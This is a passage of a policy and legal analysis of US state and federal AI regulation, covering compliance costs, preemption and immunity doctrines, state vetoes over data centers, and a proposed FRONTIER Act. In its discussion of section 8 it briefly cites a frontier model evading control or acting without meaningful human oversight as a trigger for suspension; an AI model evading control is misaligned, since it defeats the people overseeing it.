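Jones (2026) says in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that inconsistent laws can raise compliance costs, but gives no figure. In a US Chamber of Commerce publication, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) used an economic model to extend the results of a study of Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination to the whole country. They estimated that if the law reduced productivity by 1 percent, as the Colorado study projected, the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

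The model applies one strict law everywhere, so it does not measure fragmentation, and a uniform federal law with the same content would presumably cost as much. Colorado has replaced the law with a narrower one. According to Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, similar bills reached nearly 20 states and failed almost everywhere.

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, is more open about how shaky such estimates are, and calls all the ones described here "heroic". He started with California's official assessment of new privacy rules, which cover up to 52,326 businesses. The state's economists asked people in industry how long a privacy risk assessment would take and settled on 120 hours in the first year. At an average wage of $56.40, that comes to about $6,800 per business. Assuming that every covered business had to comply, Rinehart put the ten-year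 cost at $8 billion to $12 billion for risk assessments and $31 billion to $49 billion for rules on automated decisions. He also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours, and most of their answers were higher than the state's.

Only one of his examples concerns frontier developers. The Biden administration proposed that they report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Industry groups thought this estimate was far too low, and one technology executive suggested that reporting would cost each company $570,000 to $815,500.

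As a rough estimate, a developer paying the highest of those figures once each for California, New York and Illinois would spend about $2.4 million a year. That is about half a percent of $500 million, the revenue at which the heaviest state duties begin. Audits and New York's fees would add to this, but the cost looks small for companies of that size.

Smaller companies have a better case against the broader AI laws. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that big companies can afford lawyers in every state while startups cannot. Frontier laws largely avoid this problem because few startups train large enough models or earn enough to be covered.

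### Remedies short of a single authority

The argument about zip codes supports a federal floor at least as well as a ceiling, since either would protect people in every state. In Keith's account, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to the courts. A floor would still let states impose extra duties on companies, which is why the industry prefers a ceiling. One critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* complains that Obernolte and Trahan's draft replaces "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

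Bullock suggests a compromise he calls one-to-one preemption. Congress would override state rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting only if it enacted strong federal rules on the same subjects. This would end most of the duplication that Omaar describes and leave other state powers intact.

States could remove much of the duplication themselves by recognizing one another's filings. A developer would send one incident report, within the shortest deadline, and all three states would accept it. This should be easy because the definitions are so similar, and each legislature could do it by amending its own law. California's law also leaves room to align with future federal standards, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Unlike Hodges's charter, shared filing would not let one state's rules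 replace another's.

Shared paperwork would not reduce hold-up or delay. To address those problems, the states might need an interstate compact, a formal agreement that binds its members like a contract. The hosting states could transfer their separate approval powers to a joint commission that decided by majority vote, so that no single governor could withhold approval to get a highway. In the emergency example, the chance of getting approval within a day is 99 percent if at least three of five states must agree, compared with 59 percent if all five must.

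But this weakens the check, because an abusive job that needed all five campuses could go ahead with the consent of only three states.

A compact of this kind would also need the consent of Congress, which Article I of the Constitution requires for compacts between states. The Supreme Court has read the rule narrowly, applying it only to compacts that increase the states' power at the expense of federal supremacy, so states can make many routine agreements on their own. A compact creating a commission that could block federal computing jobs would surely need consent. Congress usually consents by passing a law or joint resolution, which the president can veto, so the compact would probably have to be in place before a president wanted to abuse frontier compute.

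Another remedy is to limit what the keys cover. A state might be able to refuse the mass surveillance of Americans or the replacement of a large part of the civil service, but not cyber defense or military operations abroad. This would give governors fewer chances to bargain for local favors. Disputes would then be about definitions, because a president could label a surveillance project counterterrorism, and a governor who wanted a highway could claim to be worried about privacy. A court that could hear classified evidence would have to settle these disputes. The law could also treat a governor's silence as consent after a day or two, so that a federal computing job would stop only if a governor openly refused it.

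## What the US Constitution lets a state refuse

The Constitution firmly protects a state that only withholds its own help from the federal government, but it gives far less protection to a state that tries to stop others from doing federal work. Ohio's governor wants to stop a company that is running a surveillance job for a federal agency.

### When federal law displaces state law

Congress can preempt state law expressly, by stating in a statute that states may not regulate something. Courts then mostly have to decide how broadly to read the wording. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred state laws "relating to" airline rates, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this phrase stopped state attorneys general from using ordinary consumer protection law against misleading fare advertisements. A federal limit on state AI laws could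 be just as broad if Congress worded it as loosely.

Congress can also displace state law without saying so. In field preemption, federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that states cannot regulate it at all, even by copying the federal rule. Arizona made it a state crime for immigrants not to carry registration papers that federal law already required them to carry, and the Court struck the provision down in *Arizona v. United States* (2012).

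Conflict preemption applies when a person cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law stands in the way of what Congress wanted. The second test, called the obstacle test, is looser. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued Honda because her car had no airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems, and the Court ruled that a state-law duty to install airbags would frustrate that plan. The federal statute had an express preemption clause, but as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) notes, such a clause does not rule out implied preemption, which includes conflict preemption.

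*Geier* involved a regulation, which can preempt state law because Congress gave the agency power to issue it. A president's order without a statute behind it is much weaker. In 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican nationals, because an international court had found that the United States had violated their right to consular help. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with it in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The Court held that the treaties involved could not be enforced in American courts without a further act of Congress, and that the president could not make them enforceable on his own.

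The same reasoning applies to the executive order on state AI laws that President Trump signed in December 2025. As Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, the order does not and could not preempt any state law. The Brennan Center adds that the order gives the Justice Department no new power to sue.

### The right not to help

The anti-commandeering rule bars the federal government from ordering states to pass laws or carry out federal programs. The Brady Act of 1993 told local police chiefs and sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a federal system was ready. Two sheriffs sued, and in *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not compel state officers to do this. Federal officers could still have run the checks.

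*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended the rule that Congress cannot order states to pass laws. A 1992 federal law forbade states to authorize sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to legalize. The Supreme Court struck the federal law down because an order not to pass a law commands a legislature as much as an order to pass one. The Court also said that a valid preemption statute must rest on one of Congress's powers and regulate private parties, not states. A statute phrased as an order to states can still meet this test. The Court said the Airline Deregulation Act does because it gives airlines a right to do business free of certain state rules. A federal ban on state AI laws would probably survive on the same reasoning if it gave AI companies a similar right.

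Under the rule, the federal government cannot make Ohio police guard a data center or Ohio inspectors certify one. Electricity is a partial exception. In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), the Court let Congress require state utility commissions to consider certain federal standards, because Congress could have taken over the regulation entirely.

Congress can also pay states to cooperate. In 1984 it began withholding 5 percent of federal highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Supreme Court upheld this condition in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Under *Dole*, the spending must serve the general welfare, and the condition must be clear, relate to the purpose of the money, require nothing unconstitutional and stop short of compulsion. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget.

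The Affordable Care Act went past the limit by threatening states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health program for poor people, with the loss of all their Medicaid money, which was more than 10 percent of the average state's budget. Seven justices found this coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Court did not say where the line lies between half a percent and 10 percent. Threatening to withhold highway money from a state that blocked a computing job might also fail because the two are unrelated. But a legally weak threat can still work on a poor state, and Bullock thinks the grant conditions in the 2025 order have more potential to affect state AI legislation than anything else in it.

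### Burdens on interstate commerce

Courts infer from Congress's power over commerce between the states that states may not obstruct that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

The Constitution gives states the least room when they favor their own residents. In *New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an order by state regulators that required a utility to keep the benefits of its hydroelectric power for customers in New Hampshire. A state that reserved its data centers for local companies would probably lose in court for the same reason.

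Courts usually uphold a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), such a law fails only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The company would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000, and the Court thought the benefit to the state's reputation was far too small to justify that cost.

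In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, although nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states. Bullock concludes that the best-known state AI laws would probably survive too, since they don't favor local companies and judges are unlikely to overrule a legislature on whether a safety law is worth its cost. Challengers can still invoke the *Pike* test, which most of the justices in *Ross* preserved.

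Kevin Frazier and Antoine Langrée take the opposite view in FEE's *Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2026). They think California's and New York's frontier safety laws are especially open to challenge, because those laws regulate developers before a model reaches the state and any benefit to residents is diffuse. They also argue that any law on training AI models would inevitably regulate interstate commerce. Their objection is weaker against a rule for a building inside the state, though a judge applying *Pike* could still weigh the harm to customers elsewhere.

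### Nuclear plants and the state's reasons

A 1976 California law barred construction of new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Two utilities sued, arguing that the federal Atomic Energy Act preempted the state law.

The Supreme Court agreed with much of the utilities' argument in *PG&E v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The federal government had taken over the whole field of nuclear safety, and a state that halted construction because it thought reactors were dangerous would intrude on that field. But Congress had left the states their traditional power to decide whether more power plants were needed, what kind to build and what customers should pay.

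California said its reason was economic. With nowhere to put the waste, reactors might have to shut down or become much more expensive, and customers would bear the cost. The Court accepted this explanation and declined to look for a hidden motive. It said legislators vote for the same law for different reasons, and a state that wanted no reactors could always refuse them on economic grounds. The law also did not conflict with federal licensing, because a federal license allowed a utility to build a reactor but did not require it to.

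*Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) addressed whether a state's motive matters. Virginia had banned uranium mining, and a company wanted to mine what it described as the country's largest known uranium deposit. Federal law regulates milling the ore and storing the waste, but not mining on private land. The company argued that federal law overrode the ban because Virginia was really worried about radiation from the milling and the waste. Virginia won 6 to 3. Three of the six justices in the majority rejected any inquiry into the state's true motives, while the other three thought the case could be decided without going that far.

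These cases help a state that doesn't want a new data center. Even if Congress took over the whole field of frontier AI safety, a state could probably still reject a data center because of what its power lines would cost residents, unless Congress preempted that too. But if the governor announced that the real aim was to stop dangerous AI, that would invite a preemption claim.

The cases give a state less support for refusing a federal computing job in a data center that is already operating, because California was refusing private plants that had not been built and Virginia was refusing a private mine.

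### Detention centers and federal contractors

Intergovernmental immunity can defeat a state law even when Congress has passed nothing to preempt it. The doctrine goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing the Bank of the United States. Unless Congress clearly consents, a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), for example, the Court held that the state could not punish a postal driver for lacking a state license.

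Federal contractors get less protection from state law than the federal government itself. A state can tax them, control the price of the milk they sell to the army and enforce safety rules on their building sites, even if the federal government ends up paying more. But it cannot use a contractor to control what the government does. Arkansas fined a builder working on an air force base for having no state license. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Court ruled that licensing would give the state "a virtual power of review" over the federal choice of builder. Two years later, the Court stopped California from requiring state approval of the rates the government had negotiated for moving military goods. A joint key would give a state an actual power of review.

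California went further in 2019 by banning private detention centers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relied almost entirely on such centers in the state, including two run by the GEO Group. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 8 to 3 against California in *The GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022). The court reasoned that if a state could not require a federal contractor to get a license, it could not ban the contractor altogether. The majority thought California would lose under either immunity or obstacle preemption.

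New Jersey barred the state, its local governments and private companies from making or renewing contracts for immigration detention. The law's text placed no duty on the federal government, but the Third Circuit looked at its effect and struck down the ban on private contracts by 2 to 1 in *CoreCivic, Inc. v. Governor of New Jersey* (2025). The ban would have left ICE with no company to hire in the state, so it would have had to take detainees to a center more than 250 miles away. At oral argument, New Jersey conceded that under its reasoning all fifty states could ban contractors from building weapons for the military. A ban on running AI for the military would surely alarm the same judges.

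The dissenting judge, Thomas Ambro, would have waited for Congress to act. He wrote that if Congress wants ICE to be able to hire private jailers in every state, it can pass a law saying so, and judges would not have to guess how much interference is too much. His objection is serious because the majority's test has no clear boundary.

The majority limited its ruling to a market in which the federal government is the only possible buyer. Frontier compute has many buyers, so a state rule that applied to all of them would look less like a disguised ban on federal work. But a law against predicting where protesters will meet might look much like New Jersey's, because hardly anyone except a government wants to do that.

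Later rulings have been more favorable to states that regulate detention centers without closing them. GEO usually paid detainees who worked at its Tacoma center $1 a day. Washington State applied its minimum wage to them, and in 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld judgments of $23.2 million against the company. In *The GEO Group v. Inslee*, the same court set aside an order that had blocked a Washington law regulating conditions in private detention centers and providing for unannounced inspections. In July 2026 a district judge let the state's health inspectors into the Tacoma center, which had drawn more than 3,500 complaints from detainees, according to KIRO 7's *Judge sides with WA, will permit health inspections at Tacoma detention facility* (2026). On December 7, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear GEO's appeals in the wage and inspection cases. IANS's *US top court leaves detainee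 pay ruling intact* (2026) reports that the Court gave no reasons.

Whether states can inspect private ICE detention centers remains disputed. In August 2026 a federal judge blocked Colorado from making unannounced inspections of a center run by GEO (Davis 2026, *Colorado suffers defeat in lawsuit against private ICE facility over local oversight*). A refusal to hear an appeal sets no national precedent, so other courts can still side with the contractors.

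The Washington cases offer limited support to a state that wants to monitor a data center. A health inspector can check a kitchen without seeing anything secret, but an inspector who asked what a classified computing job was doing would be seeking information that the federal government controls. A court would probably see that as interference with the job itself.

### One order, four data centers

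Suppose Ohio passes a law against using AI to track peaceful protesters. The law applies to every customer and lets a state official order a data center to stop. If the official sends that order to an operating data center, whether it has to obey depends on whose work it is doing and who controls the site.

| The data center | What decides the case | Likely result | How secure the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
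| Private, doing private work | Preemption and the dormant Commerce Clause | Ohio wins | Fairly secure until Congress acts |
| Private, under federal contract | Intergovernmental immunity and obstacle preemption | Ohio loses | Fairly secure for a veto, unsettled for milder rules |
| On federal land, doing federal work | Federal control of the land, and immunity | Ohio loses | Very secure on a military base |
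| Seized by federal order | Whether the seizure is lawful, then immunity | Ohio loses if it is | Depends on the statute behind the order |

If a private company is tracking the protesters for its own purposes, Ohio is using its ordinary police power. No federal AI law yet blocks the state law, which doesn't favor local companies. The company's best defense is probably the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated Vermont's limits on using prescription records for marketing as a restriction on speech. The company could also demand a fair hearing.

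When a federal agency is the customer, a state order to stop the job vetoes a federal decision, which *Leslie Miller* and the detention cases forbid. The Ninth and Third Circuits' rulings do not bind courts in Ohio, which is in the Sixth Circuit. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court split four to four over how to analyze neutral state rules for companies that sell to the military. Ohio could use that split to defend a reporting duty or a safety rule, but it would do little to defend an order to stop the job.

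Ohio's best reply is that the surveillance is illegal, because immunity covers only what the federal government has authority to do. But a federal court would decide whether it is illegal, and courts can read federal authority broadly. In 1889 a deputy US marshal guarding a Supreme Court justice shot and killed a man in California, and the state held him for murder. The Court freed him in *In re Neagle* (1890), although no statute specifically provided for bodyguards.

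A contractor that obeys an illegal government instruction takes some legal risk. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *GEO Group v. Menocal* that following the government's directions can give a contractor a defense to liability, but not immunity from suit. Manfredi (2026), in *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*, explains that a contractor whose defense fails before trial must now wait until the case ends to appeal. A lawsuit could therefore last long enough to produce evidence, unless the government persuaded a judge to keep the evidence secret.

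Many military bases are federal enclaves, land over which the state has given up its jurisdiction. New state laws generally do not apply there unless Congress allows them to. The principle also covers other federal sites. In *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), which involved a federally owned uranium plant in Ohio, the Supreme Court said that a private contractor doing the government's work there was shielded from direct state regulation. Ohio still won because Congress had let states apply their workers' compensation laws to federal property.

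A private tenant doing private work on ordinary federal land has less protection from state law. *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987) let California require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest. A lease of federal land would not by itself exempt a commercial data center from state environmental rules.

**Seizure.** If the president lawfully takes over the campus, it becomes a federal operation and the state cannot stop it, just as Maryland could not stop the mail. If the seizure is unlawful, the campus's legal status does not change, and Ohio's order has the same legal force as before.

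### Where a check would matter most

States have less power over compute that is more closely tied to the federal executive's own operations. Ohio could probably stop a private company from tracking protesters, but it probably couldn't stop a federal intelligence agency from doing so, even though the agency's power to arrest people makes its tracking far more dangerous. A president who expected resistance could also move the work from a commercial data center to a military base, where the state's legal position is weakest.

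The federal government's immunity from state control applies whether a governor is resisting tyranny or protecting segregation. Judges ask whether the state is controlling a federal function, and a state-held key to AI compute is meant to do that. If they struck down the key, the state would have to sue like any other plaintiff.

Congress can consent to state control of federal activities that the Constitution would otherwise forbid. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that federal facilities in Kentucky did not need state air pollution permits, because Congress had not clearly required them. Congress amended the Clean Air Act the following year to require such permits. It could likewise require the hosting state's consent for some federal computing jobs, although a president would probably argue that this interfered with the command of the armed forces.

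Governors once had a veto of roughly this kind. From 1952, federal law required a governor's consent before the National Guard could go on active duty for training when there was no emergency. In 1985 two governors refused to let their troops train abroad. Congress responded in 1986 by barring governors from withholding consent over the location or purpose of training abroad. Minnesota's governor sued, and in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Congress could take the veto away.

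## The fight over federal preemption since 2025

Congress can displace most state AI laws by passing a statute. Its members have tried several times since 2025, but none of the attempts had become law by early December 2026. Without a statute, the White House has pressed states to drop their AI laws, with some success.

### Two failures in Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill, a tax and spending package that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Bullock describes it as a ban on all state AI laws except generally applicable ones, with essentially nothing to replace them. A generally applicable law, such as a fraud statute, covers everyone and affects AI only incidentally. Senators first replaced the direct ban with a condition on broadband money, because their budget rules exclude provisions that don't affect federal spending or revenue.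 On July 1 they voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The Senate's support for state AI laws was weaker than the vote suggests. A compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years had just collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to strike the ban.

Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. House Republican leaders were considering this route by November 17 (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*), and President Trump promoted it on social media the next day. The proposed language would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This attempt also failed, and the White House turned to an executive order.

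### The executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order gave instructions to federal agencies but did not itself displace any state law. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful, but the law stays in force until a judge agrees.

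The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to cover laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category particularly threatens frontier safety laws, which mostly require disclosure.

States on the list would lose their "non-deployment" money, the part of their share of a $42 billion federal program for extending internet service that they can spend on things other than building networks. Agencies also had to determine whether they could withhold other discretionary grants from states with such laws unless those states signed binding agreements not to enforce them during the grant. The constitutional limits on spending conditions would apply to all of these threats.

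Trump also directed two White House advisers to recommend legislation for a national framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. The terms of that recommendation matter more for a state key than anything else in the order. The advisers were not to propose preempting lawful state laws on child safety, on state governments' own use of AI, or on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from generally applicable permitting reforms. The White House therefore targeted state rules about AI models but left alone the powers over land and electricity that a governor would probably use first.

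This protection is weak because it limits only what two advisers may recommend, not what the Justice Department may sue over or what Congress may pass. The exception for permitting reforms could also be large, since a federal law that sped up permits for every big construction project would apply to data centers too.

### A framework, a lawsuit and a policy statement

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its legislative framework, a request to Congress with no legal force. *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism* (Ko and Stroud, 2026) notes that the framework dropped the explicit threats about funding and promised to respect the states' traditional powers over fraud, consumer protection and child safety. But the framework did not rescind the December order, so the order's instructions to agencies remained in effect.

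A lawsuit was the first move that could have produced a binding result, because a federal judge can bar a state from enforcing its law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. The company cited both the order and the framework, and the Justice Department joined the suit. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law. That left nothing to decide about the old law, so the government's legal theories went untested.

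The new Colorado law mostly requires notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it once before Trump's order, so the lawsuit does not fully explain the change.

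Trump's order also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, 90 days to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require AI models to change truthful outputs. The theory is that a model altered in this way deceives its users. On July 1, nearly four months late, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had already replaced its law.

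EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even a final statement would only give the commission's reading of its own statute. A judge could disagree with that reading, and the statement would lack the force of the airbag regulation in *Geier*. The order set up one route to an actual regulation by having the Federal Communications Commission consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. But it is doubtful that Congress gave a telecommunications regulator power over AI developers.

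### Whether pressure works without law

Ko and Stroud argue that the federal measures can work without being upheld in court. They call the result "managed federalism," in which states keep their legal authority but federal threats make legislators reluctant to use it. They think courts are badly placed to correct this. Judges can resolve a conflict between two laws, but they have nothing to review when legislators abandon a bill. Only the affected states would have standing to challenge the order, although their residents lose something too. The Supreme Court also developed its limits on coercive funding conditions in cases about statutes, where Congress had at least voted on the condition.

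Their best example is Utah. Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. These companies would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate.

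The Arizona example is weaker. Ko and Stroud took part in early discussions there about requiring a label on AI-generated or altered media likely to mislead people. Legislators showed interest before the December order and lost it afterwards, but the proposal was so early that it could have died for many reasons.

One objection is that states have kept passing AI laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against. Ko and Stroud anticipated this objection, arguing that the volume of legislation is a poor measure and that a better one is whether laws aimed at AI developers and frontier systems stall or get weaker.

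The record is mixed by that measure. New York's governor signed the state's frontier safety law within days of the order. Illinois followed seven months later with a stricter one. All three states with frontier safety laws, the subject of AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), have Democratic governors. Fewer states enacted any AI law in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, but four legislatures, including Texas's, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

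So the pressure seems to work mainly on the president's own party. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* lists direct pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah as a separate tactic from the order and the attempts at preemption. In Utah, party loyalty could explain the outcome without any threat to the state's money. The effect may not last. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote. Many things affect a primary, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not stop him from winning.

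### The Great American AI Act draft

Congress took up preemption again in June 2026, when Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it paired preemption with federal rules. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire federally licensed auditors. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that section 121 would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

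Trahan's staff argued that states would keep an important role because their attorneys general could receive the companies' nonpublic reports and help enforce the federal rules, so that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)). This resembles the argument for a second keyholder, but the attorneys general would be enforcing federal rules against companies and could not refuse the federal government anything.

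Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone had proposed, but that Congress should still reject it as written. His main objection was to the phrase "specifically regulating", which appears in no existing preemption statute. It is narrower than "relating to", the phrase in the airline case, but broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in an older federal law on spam email, which preempts only state laws that name the forbidden subject. Bullock expected judges to ask what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate.

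Read that way, section 121 would have displaced much more than the three frontier safety laws. Bullock's list includes a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, California's law on disclosing training data, and Colorado's new, milder law. The section might also have displaced child safety rules for chatbots if a company could comply only by changing how it trained the model. Bullock expects more ambitious laws from the states, and he worried most that the draft would block those they might pass between 2027 and 2029.

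He also found a gap on the federal side. If an auditor concluded that a developer's precautions were inadequate, it was unclear whether the developer would have to do anything.

For a state key, the draft's important distinction was between development and use. "Development" covered training and the other steps before a model's release, so a state could not have required its own approval for a large training run. A law against using a finished model to track protesters would probably have survived, because the draft preserved state rules on what happens after release.

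Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the draft's preemption a "generational mistake" (Roll Call (2026)). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the clause in court against state laws. Democrats in Congress split between compromising with Republicans and holding out for sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

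### A federal power to suspend a model

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft's parts on frontier AI and introduced them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Bullock, who had opposed the draft, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws (Capitol Releases).

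Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

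The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, and could replace it with a final order after making a full written finding. If the developer and the department took all the time allowed, the process would run as follows.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
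| 40 | Last day for the department to decide the matter after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order at the hearing, but could also choose the hearing officer. Final orders could be renewed any number of times, for 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

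Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A Secretary could therefore suspend a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and avoid ordinary review, though not twice on the same facts. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge paused it. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of every order within three days.

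These limits would improve on the Fable 5 order in June, which had no such process. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt.

But this rule depends on the government's stated or provable reason. A president who wanted to punish a company could cite another reason, such as a contract dispute or a foreign employee's access to the model. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive.

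### The state duties that section 9 would bar

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of how they handle catastrophic risk, third-party audits, and incident reporting. A company could argue about whether "new" covers existing laws. The sponsors evidently think it does, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

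This ban is much narrower than the June draft's and would not affect most of the other laws on Bullock's list. It is harsher in one respect, because section 9 has no expiry date, while the June ban would have expired after three years.

The part on audits also covers any requirement, tied to catastrophic risk, that a developer obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" as a condition of training or releasing a model. This wording would clearly cover a state license for large training runs. No state has such a license, but it is one of the simplest forms a state key could take.

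States could still enforce generally applicable laws and regulate how people use AI, including through criminal and privacy law, as long as they put no duties on developers about building or releasing models. Ohio's law against tracking protesters fits that exception. The bill would not generally displace zoning or electricity rules, because those fall outside the three areas, but an audit requirement written into a power contract would be harder to defend.

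State attorneys general would keep the enforcement role from the June draft. Those who opted in would receive audit reports and could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general could pause such a suit by bringing a federal case over the same violations. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours so that the Secretary could consider a suspension order. States, including their governors, would have no say in that decision.

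### How many keyholders the bill would leave

At present, a developer can stop its own model, and the federal government has shown that it can force a developer to withdraw one. Section 8 would give the Commerce Secretary formal power to stop a model even if its developer wanted to run it. This would be close to joint control, although no one would need the Secretary's consent in advance. Section 9 would prevent states from using licensing to gain a similar power.

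The Secretary owes the job to the president, so for someone worried about a president abusing frontier compute, the two count as one party controlling it. Judges in Washington can check how the executive uses that control, but they can't exercise it themselves.

The bill does even less about the government's own use of AI. It gives the executive a way to stop a dangerous developer, but it gives nobody a new way to stop the executive from using AI dangerously. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the secret legal memo in the Ohio story could matter here too. Spying on protesters would rarely meet the definition anyway, because it doesn't injure 50 people in one incident.

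It could also increase the executive's advantage. An order may apply only to particular people or purposes, so if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk in public hands, the Secretary could suspend it for everyone except federal agencies. That might be sensible in a cyber emergency, but it would also leave the president with a more capable model than anyone else was allowed to use. A hosting state could not get around such an order by keeping the machines running, because the order would bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer break it, presumably including the data center's operator.

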